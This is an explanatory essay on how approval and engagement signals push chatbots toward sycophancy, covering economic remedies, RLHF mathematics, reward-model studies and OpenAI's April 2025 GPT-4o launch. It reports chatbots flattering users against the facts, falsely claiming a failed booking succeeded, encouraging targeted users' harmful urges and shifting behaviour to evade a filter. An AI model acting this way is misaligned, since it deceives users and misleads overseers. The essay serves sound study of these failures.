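# Aligning AI developers' incentives with social cost instead of user satisfaction

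## What user ratings measure and which costs they miss

Companies that build AI chatbots decide what to build partly by measuring how much people like and use them. Those measures leave out some of the harm a chatbot does, because users do not notice it or it falls on other people. Economists use the term *social cost* for all the costs of a product, whoever bears them, and for a century they have studied how to make companies account for costs that their customers never complain about. Several proposals apply that work to AI, including liability rules, insurance, taxes and legal duties toward users. They all aim to make a developer earn less from a product the more harm it does, even when users like it.

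### Approval and engagement

A *user satisfaction signal* is any measure of how much users like or use a product. One kind is an *approval signal*, a direct judgement of a response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Another is an *engagement metric*, a measure of use, such as how many people open the product on a given day (its daily active users), how many return the next week, or how long they stay. People who press a thumbs-up know they are judging something, but people who open an app usually don't think of that as a judgement, so the developer has to infer one from the visit.

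In an April 2025 update, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to train its model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a release, the company also runs an *A/B test*, which gives different versions of a product to different users, and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The review also includes tests of mathematics and coding, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by staff.

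Engagement metrics matter most as business targets. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, though some colleagues struggled to see the point. By October 2025, an internal memo had set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The company had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users by then, but was only about to get there in July 2026, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in BG2Pod's podcast interview *ChatGPT* (2026) that he watches weekly users but cares most about whether people still come back after three months, and that revenue follows from this long-term retention. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy*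 (2025) includes, among its questions for AI companies, whether executives' pay depends on user growth.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A return often does show that, but people also go back to things that flatter them.

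Approval signals affect a model most directly through *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate examples of good answers. People then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers by how much people would probably like them. The chatbot answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the reward model does the scoring, nobody has to read each answer, and any quirk of taste in the original comparisons can spread through the chatbot's behaviour. If people lean toward answers that agree with them, for example, the chatbot can learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*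 (2026) analyses this effect formally.

### A quarrel, and who pays for the answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or good judgement support. Telling users they are right when they are is not sycophancy. OpenAI found that its April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

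Suppose a man quarrels with his partner about an evening she spent with friends and asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. The chatbot has only his account. A candid version might ask how she would describe the quarrel, or point out that, by his own account, he never told her the evening mattered to him. An agreeable version tells him that his hurt makes sense and that she ignored his needs. He feels better, gives the answer a thumbs-up and comes back the next day to tell it more.

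This may hurt him later. If he does not apologise, the quarrel may drag on and might even end a relationship he would have wanted to save. Economists call such a loss an *internality*, meaning harm to the user that the user does not take into account when choosing or rating the product. The term applies here if he mistakes sympathy for an assessment, but not if he knows he is getting sympathy rather than advice and wants it, because he has then weighed the matter himself.

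His partner loses straight away. She faces someone who is surer he is right and less willing to make up, because of a conversation she had no part in. Her loss is an *external cost*, meaning harm to people who are neither the developer nor the user. Experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect on users. People discussed real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot, and those who talked to a sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict, and keener to go on using the model.

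Answers of this kind are common enough for their effects to add up. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, Claude's developer, sampled roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison 2026). ChatGPT has far more users. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion a week, though that count may include duplicates (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). If even a small fraction of those people become a little slower to apologise, the effects reach children, friends and colleagues who have never heard of the conversations,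 and may in time change what people expect of one another.

This public cost is also external, and it is the most speculative part of the case. The nearest analogy is social media. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that systems tuned to individual reactions can produce results across millions of people that few of them would have chosen, such as political hostility. But posts on a social network spread, and reactions to them affect what everyone sees. A private answer about a quarrel mostly isn't shared, so the harm may be just the sum of many small harms, without the runaway growth that Lerman describes.

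### What a rating cannot record

The man pressed the thumbs-up seconds after reading the answer. His rating could record only how the answer felt, because he had not yet spoken to his partner. Similarly, OpenAI wrote of its April 2025 update in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Lerman argues more generally that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from those reactions.

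Collecting the rating a month later might not help much, because the man would still know only the answer he got and could not compare his life with the one in which he got the candid answer. He may even remember the chatbot as the only one that took his side. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and put more trust in the model that gave them.

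Ratings are still useful. When a chatbot writes code that does not run, the user finds out within a minute, bears the consequences himself and can report the problem with one click. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings can mislead when the result comes late, when the user cannot trace it to the answer, or when someone else suffers it. Advice about other people tends to have all three features.

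Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that retention covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, and that people should eventually leave a product that makes their lives worse. That is a fair point about harms that people notice and blame on the product. In the quarrel, though, retention could rise because of the harm, since a man whose partner has left him may have more time to use the chatbot. OpenAI has said that it is working on measures of real-world usefulness over the long term, and a good follow-up survey could reveal some internalities. But the survey would still go to the user and not to his partner, who has no account and no way to rate the response.

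### Charging for the harm

The standard remedy in economics is to *internalise* the missing costs, which means making whoever causes a cost bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions. The English economist Arthur Pigou made the case for this in 1920, using factory smoke as one of his examples. The factory's owner pays for coal and wages but not for the neighbours' dirty air, so the price of the goods is too low and the factory makes too many of them. A *Pigouvian tax*, set equal to the harm an activity does to others, corrects the price. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI and stress that governments often find the harm hard to estimate.

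An invented example shows how the remedy is supposed to work. A developer can release either of two versions of a chatbot. Per user and year, the candid version earns 10 dollars and does 1 dollar of harm, while the agreeable version earns 12 dollars, because people use it more, and does 5 dollars of harm. The developer bears none of the harm in either case. For simplicity, each version's earnings stand for all the good it does.

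| Dollars per user and year (invented) | Candid | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 10 | 12 |
| Harm to users and others | 1 | 5 |
| Result for society | 9 | 7 |
| Developer's result, bearing none of the harm | 10 | 12 |
| Developer's result, bearing half of it | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Developer's result, bearing all of it | 9 | 7 |

If the developer bears none of the harm, it picks the agreeable version and gains 2 dollars, while society ends up 2 dollars worse off. An A/B test would favor the same version because it measures earnings and use but not the harm. If the developer bears a share *s* of the harm, the candid version leaves it with 10 − *s* dollars and the agreeable one with 12 − 5*s*, so the candid version is more profitable once *s* exceeds one half. This threshold is the extra earnings from agreeableness divided by the extra harm, here 2 over 4. A charge for only part of the harm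 can therefore change the decision, but the share has to be larger when flattery is more profitable. If the agreeable version earned 13 dollars, the developer would have to bear more than three quarters of the harm.

To change the developer's choice, the payment has to rise with the harm. A flat charge of 3 dollars per user would leave 7 dollars for the candid version and 9 for the agreeable one, so the developer would still choose the agreeable one. Somebody therefore has to measure the harm or find a workable proxy for it. An agreeable chatbot could still be the better choice under such a charge. If the agreeable version earned 15 dollars, it would beat the candid one by a dollar even after the developer paid for all the harm, and on these assumptions society would be better off with it.

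The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that private bargaining could reach the same result without a tax, if bargaining cost nothing. In the example, the people harmed lose 4 dollars more under the agreeable version than under the candid one, and the developer gains only 2 dollars more. They could pay the developer 3 dollars to release the candid version, which would leave both sides a dollar better off. If the law instead gave them the right to refuse the extra harm, the developer would have to pay them at least 4 dollars to accept it, which would not be worthwhile for a gain of 2. The developer would release the candid version in both cases, and the legal right would only determine whether the people harmed had to pay for it.

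Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and here it would cost far more than the few dollars a year at stake. The partner does not know that the conversation took place. If she did, she would have to show that the answer changed the man's behaviour, find the many others in her position, and persuade them to help pay for a change to the model that would benefit them whether they paid or not. The man is better placed because he is a customer and could ask for candour, but he is unlikely to bargain over a harm he has not noticed.

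That leaves arrangements that put the cost on the developer from outside, or change who makes its decisions and on what information:

- *Liability*: courts make the developer pay for harm, either on proof that it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or without such proof (strict liability).
- *Insurance and financial guarantees*: the developer pays premiums that reflect its risk, or sets money aside before anyone is hurt.
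- *Taxes*: the state charges for the harm, or for something measurable that goes with it.
- *Duties of loyalty*: the law obliges the developer to put users' interests ahead of its own.
- *Design laws*: legislators require or forbid particular features, with penalties for breach.
- *Company governance*: boards, owners or pay schemes give harm a weight in decisions alongside growth.
- *Outside checks*: independent assessors test the product and report what they find.

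## How training on approval makes a model more agreeable

RLHF makes a chatbot more agreeable only under certain conditions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies those conditions. It traces how a bias in the raters' choices passes into the reward model's scores and then into the chatbot's answers.

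### From choices to scores to answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that he thinks it does. For simplicity, assume every response either endorses this false belief ($A = 1$) or corrects it ($A = 0$).

Developers usually fit the reward model to the raters' choices with the *Bradley-Terry model*. This assumes that the chance of a rater picking response $y$ over response $y'$ to the prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

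$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores half a point higher than the other wins about 62% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%.

The training that follows includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started with, the *base model*. If it worked perfectly, the chatbot would give each response with probability

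$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the base model gives the response, $\beta$ (beta) is how hard the training pushes toward high scores, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This kind of training only reweights the base model's responses, so a response the base model would never give still has a probability of zero.

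The change in how often the chatbot agrees then follows in one line:

$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So agreement rises exactly when, among the responses the base model already gives, the agreeing ones carry more weight on average than the correcting ones. If the training pushes only gently, the average scores are enough to tell the direction. Agreement rises if the *mean gap* is positive:

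$$\Delta(x) = \text{E}_{\text{base}}[r \mid A=1] - \text{E}_{\text{base}}[r \mid A=0] > 0$$

Suppose the base model endorses the belief about muscle 30% of the time, all agreeing responses score 1.0, all correcting responses score 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Response | Share before | Score | Weight, $e^{\beta r}$ | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
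| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

Agreement rises from 30% to about 54%, even though the raters behind these scores chose the agreeing response in only 62 of 100 comparisons. With $\beta$ at 4, agreement would reach 76%.

The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees before training. A model that endorsed the belief only 2% of the time would go to about 5%, because it gives so few agreeing responses to reweight. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that a model confident in its own knowledge is therefore largely protected. This protection is weaker for answers about a quarrel than for answers about muscle, because a model that has only one side's account has little basis for confidence.

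Training harder can reverse the effect on agreement. Suppose agreeing responses always score 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, scores 3. Agreement has the higher average score and rises when $\beta$ is 0.5, but it falls when $\beta$ is 1 because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high-scoring correction. Similarly, rare high-scoring flattery can make agreement rise even when corrections score higher on average.

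### Which choices create the gap

The scores come from the raters, so a gap in the scores should go back to their choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can create it, since comparisons within either group leave the two groups level. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* averages what the raters did in those comparisons:

$$B(x) = \text{E}_{y_1}\,\text{E}_{y_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

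The term in brackets is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, $B$ equals the mean gap, so a positive $B$ means gentle training will increase agreement.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward than correction, because a few overwhelming defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will on average favour correction. Raters' choices may also fit no single set of scores, for instance when they prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. A positive $B$ then guarantees a positive gap only if $B$ exceeds a margin that grows with the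 reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

$B$ measures a preference for whatever the user believes, not a lean toward one side of a debate. It can be positive both for a prompt that defends a policy and for one that attacks it, so a developer who balances the data between, for example, left and right will not remove this preference.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested the theory on factual questions, many of them about common misconceptions. They added to each question either a tentative wrong guess from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). They then had a language model write 128 responses to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three publicly available reward models scored all the responses.

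The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, but these questions had known right answers, so a reward model should do well on them.

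The gap may also partly reflect differences in style. Instructions to support the user can make a response warmer or more confident as well as more agreeable, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Companies also use larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

A further test examined whether the gap predicts behaviour. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the mistaken user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, but it was not guaranteed, since the gap was measured on responses that a different model had been instructed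 to write. A chatbot trained with RLHF also agreed with mistaken users more often than the version before RLHF.

### Do people prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, was an early and influential test of whether human raters favor agreement. The researchers first found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices that Anthropic had collected, and had a language model describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. In a statistical model that used these features to predict which response the person had chosen, agreement with the user's beliefs was among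 the most predictive. However, no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

The effects of training were less clear-cut. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select answers in a best-of-N test, two forms of sycophancy decreased, but the answers were still more sycophantic than when the same reward model was prompted to value truth. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so RLHF can't be the only cause. Imitating human text and example answers probably also contributes.

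The newest evidence is more favourable to the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement with the user. It used an AI grader, which matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, to assess how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its measure is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (an open website where people compare models' answers to their own questions) and Community Alignment (judgements from annotators in five countries).

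| Preference for the more agreeable response, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right, which weakens the explanation that raters just like flattery. But a reward model trained on many deserved agreements may still learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the data to check it.

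The bottom row is the closest match to the quarrel between the man and his partner. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred responses that agreed with claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred responses that disagreed. The preference evidently depends a good deal on who does the rating and what instructions they follow.

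*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts train more sycophantic models than ratings from other people. A rater may reward agreement because it seems kind, even when he doesn't share the user's belief, or because he holds the belief himself. The second motive is strongest when he wrote the prompt, since the mistake is his own.

The Meta figures partly fit this conjecture. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, and they showed by far the largest lean in the moral and interpersonal row. But across all claims, the lean was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, whose paid workers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt. A better test would show the same pairs of answers to the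 person who asked and to strangers. If the conjecture is right, it counts against the thumbs-up button, which always collects the opinion of the person who asked.

### Training on the user's own thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking system failed and the user could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up for encouragement to act on it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them.

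When only 2% of the users in the second setting rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change, and an average over all users would also have hidden the problem.

Ordinary precautions helped only partly. Williams and colleagues added safety data to the training mix, up to three quarters of the total, but this improved the chatbot's test scores more than its behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned instead to talk people out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

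The experiment used only simulated users, who rewarded harm because the researchers had written them that way. It shows that a model can find and exploit users who reward harm, if such users exist and their ratings go into training. OpenAI's April 2025 update, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, flattered people in general, so it is not evidence of the narrow targeting seen in the simulation.

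Later work shows that models adjust their answers to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user immediately before a question that invited undeserved agreement. Such agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were artificial, and today's strongest models are newer than those tested. Still, many chatbots now keep notes on their users, and those notes contain the kind of information that the model in the 2024 experiment used to pick its targets.

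### Subtracting points for agreement

If agreement scores too high when the user is wrong, the developer can lower its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\text{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r} \mid A=1]}{\text{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r} \mid A=0]}\right\}$$

In the muscle example, the penalty is ln(7.39 / 2.72) / 2, or 0.5. Agreeing and correcting responses now both score 0.5, so their weights are equal and agreement returns to 30%. The resulting chatbot is closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other chatbot that agrees no more often than the base model, so in theory it keeps as much as possible of what else the training taught. A single average penalty is more practical than a separate one for every prompt. No one has yet followed the proof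 with a training run to measure how much helpfulness survives, though earlier experiments with a cruder penalty did reduce sycophancy.

The penalty only prevents an increase, so the 30% remains. It also applies only where the user's belief is false, which the developer has to be able to determine. That is fairly easy for the belief about muscle and fat, but for the quarrel the developer would need the partner's account, which nobody collected. Penalising all agreement would produce a chatbot that contradicts users even when they are right.

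The penalty also needs a detector that can distinguish agreement from correction, and agreement is often subtle. A response can side with the man just by leaving out the obvious objection. Suppose, in the muscle example, that the detector catches four fifths of agreeing responses and misses the subtlest fifth, which keep their score of 1.0. Total agreement then ends at about 37%, and the subtle kind grows from 6% of all responses to 15%. Training against an imperfect detector shifts flattery toward the forms it misses, much as the filter did in the booking experiment.

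*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a related attempt, in which researchers found and removed a pattern of activity inside reward models that separates agreement from disagreement. They measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one because the user suggested it. Removing the pattern lowered this rate from 54.5% to 30.2% for one small reward model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on mathematics questions. So the agreement signal does not seem to be in one place that a developer can reliably remove.

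### Asking later

Another possible remedy is to ask for the rating after the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out. The advice itself can make that guess too optimistic, so training on such ratings rewards false optimism. Waiting for real outcomes takes time and may expose people to harm, so they had a language model simulate the outcome before they collected the rating. The simulation may be wrong, but a flattering answer can't improve the simulated outcome, which removes the incentive to flatter.

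Researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings made with hindsight. If a customer needed a television with 8K resolution and none on offer had it, the first version learned to claim that some did, while the second admitted that none did. AI judges supplied the ratings for training, and 200 people then used the finished assistants.

| Results with 200 people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
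|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have released the worse assistant or had no basis for choosing between the two. This is strong evidence that later feedback can help when the result is clear once it arrives, such as whether a television has a particular resolution. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the benefit was small. The assistant trained on later feedback scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 0.685 for the model before either training.

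Relationships are harder to simulate. The simulator would need to predict how the partner reacts, knowing her only from the man's description. Liang and colleagues define value as value to the user, so the man would judge the result by what it does for him. If he wins the argument and she gives up seeing her friends, he may still give an excellent rating in hindsight.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes a simpler approach and uses the user's next message as the hindsight. The method compares the probability the model gives each word of its earlier answer with and without the user's reply in view, then lowers the probability of words that look mistaken in light of the reply. This works well when a user replies that he asked for only a yes or no. In the quarrel, the man's next message comes before he has spoken to his partner and probably thanks the chatbot for understanding,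 so it can't show how the advice turned out.

### Changing who judges

Raters who did not write the prompt have no stake in the user being right, but they can still lack the knowledge to tell. In a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers without internet access compared a persuasive defence of a misconception with a helpful correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A rater's own state may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in that state as a separate source of bias and proposes an audit to detect them.

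Independent raters also know less than the user about whether an answer worked, which is a serious loss for code. For the quarrel, they can at least imagine the partner's side, which the man may not do in his anger, and they could be instructed to. The figures for Community Alignment suggest that different raters with different instructions can reverse the lean. But independent raters would still be guessing at the partner's interests from the man's account.

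Training on written principles goes further and replaces the human judge with an AI model that follows a text. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which discourages sycophancy. Unlike a thumbs-up, a text can name people outside the conversation, but the judge may not apply it as intended. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had a model called Gemma use Claude's constitution to choose between responses, then fitted a reward model to its choices. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see the error because the reward model's scores were a weighted sum of named qualities. They suggest forbidding positive weights on qualities that the developer wants to discourage, which only works for faults that someone has thought to list.

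The wording of the principles can introduce the problem too, even when most people would approve the rules at a glance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small model under such rules and under rules that favoured the opposite value. Undeserved agreement averaged 39.9% under the original rules and 36.9% under the opposite ones, a modest difference that was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they looked likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions.

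### Aiming at well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose its role, such as a concierge that does what they ask or a coach that challenges them, and could overrule its objections. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for coding, summaries and other work where people can judge the result immediately.

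The hard part is turning well-being into a training signal. The most direct way is to follow people for weeks and favour the conversations they regret least, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper way is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The cheapest way is to score each response for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective. This requires no follow-up, but researchers would first have to show that the scores predict outcomes that matter.

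Critics can object that follow-up invites surveillance, and that a company has no business deciding what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would volunteer for the mode and the follow-up, and that developers already shape people's lives through engagement metrics that nobody audits. The second answer is stronger. Relying on volunteers has a drawback, since the people who most want a chatbot to take their side are unlikely to switch on a mode that stops it from doing so.

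The man's partner has no say in which mode he picks. The proposal would add constraints on harm to others, but it includes no method for measuring that harm. Scoring responses for perspective-taking looks more promising. It would reward the candid answer, which includes a question about how she would describe the evening, and the developer could do it without contacting her. But the score would measure a quality of the answer, not what happened to her afterwards.

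A developer would also have to want the mode to succeed, but if the coach helped the man make up with his partner, he might not come back the next day.

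## How usage metrics decide which model is released

Training produces many candidate models, and the developer must choose one to release. If it chooses by A/B test, user satisfaction is used both to train the models and to decide which one to launch. The test is then unlikely to catch a tendency to flatter that a model learned from users' ratings, because users are again the judges. In effect, the company runs best-of-N selection on whole models, building several chatbots and keeping the one people like most.

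### OpenAI's checks before a launch

In its May 2025 account of the April update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI described how it reviews new versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model and had received five major updates in a year. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine the promising ones into a single model, and run four kinds of check on it.

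| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on trials, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model helps people with harmful aims, plus its answers on suicide and health | No obstacle reported |
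| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

By default, only OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. These focused mainly on misuse by malicious users, rather than on ordinary users who want to hear that they were right about a quarrel. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

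The company ran the A/B test last, when it already believed the model was an improvement. Whoever made the final decision therefore had fresh figures from real users and the impressions of a few colleagues. No rule gave those impressions any particular weight, so this was the step where user satisfaction could override a warning.

### The April 2025 update

The update changed the model's use of feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the age of its data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably also made the model more sycophantic. If, for example, the main reward is 0.3 points higher for correcting the user and the thumbs reward is 0.5 points higher for agreeing, the total is higher for agreeing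 once the thumbs reward has more than three fifths of the main reward's weight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct how the company chose the model. Engineers had made many versions, and OpenAI A/B tested a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise.

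OpenAI had no release test that could settle the disagreement. Its public rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's only grounds for holding back an update with good scores were its testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

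The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. In one, a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

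The public hated a model that the A/B testers had liked, possibly because each tester saw only their own conversations, where a compliment may seem earned. After the launch, people could compare answers online and see that everyone was getting the same compliments. An A/B test can't detect a fault that users notice only when they compare answers.

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. But GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. So OpenAI withdrew the more obviously sycophantic update within days and made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

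### Admissions, employees' accounts and motive

OpenAI has admitted the added reward, the missing test, the testers' doubts, and the decision to launch because users had responded well, which it described as "the wrong call". The detail about daily returns comes from employees who spoke to reporters, some anonymously.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. Both accounts can be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, the people who approved HH could have known exactly what was wrong with it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who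 had authorised the release and what score the model had to reach, and noted that OpenAI had not published its internal benchmarks for launches.

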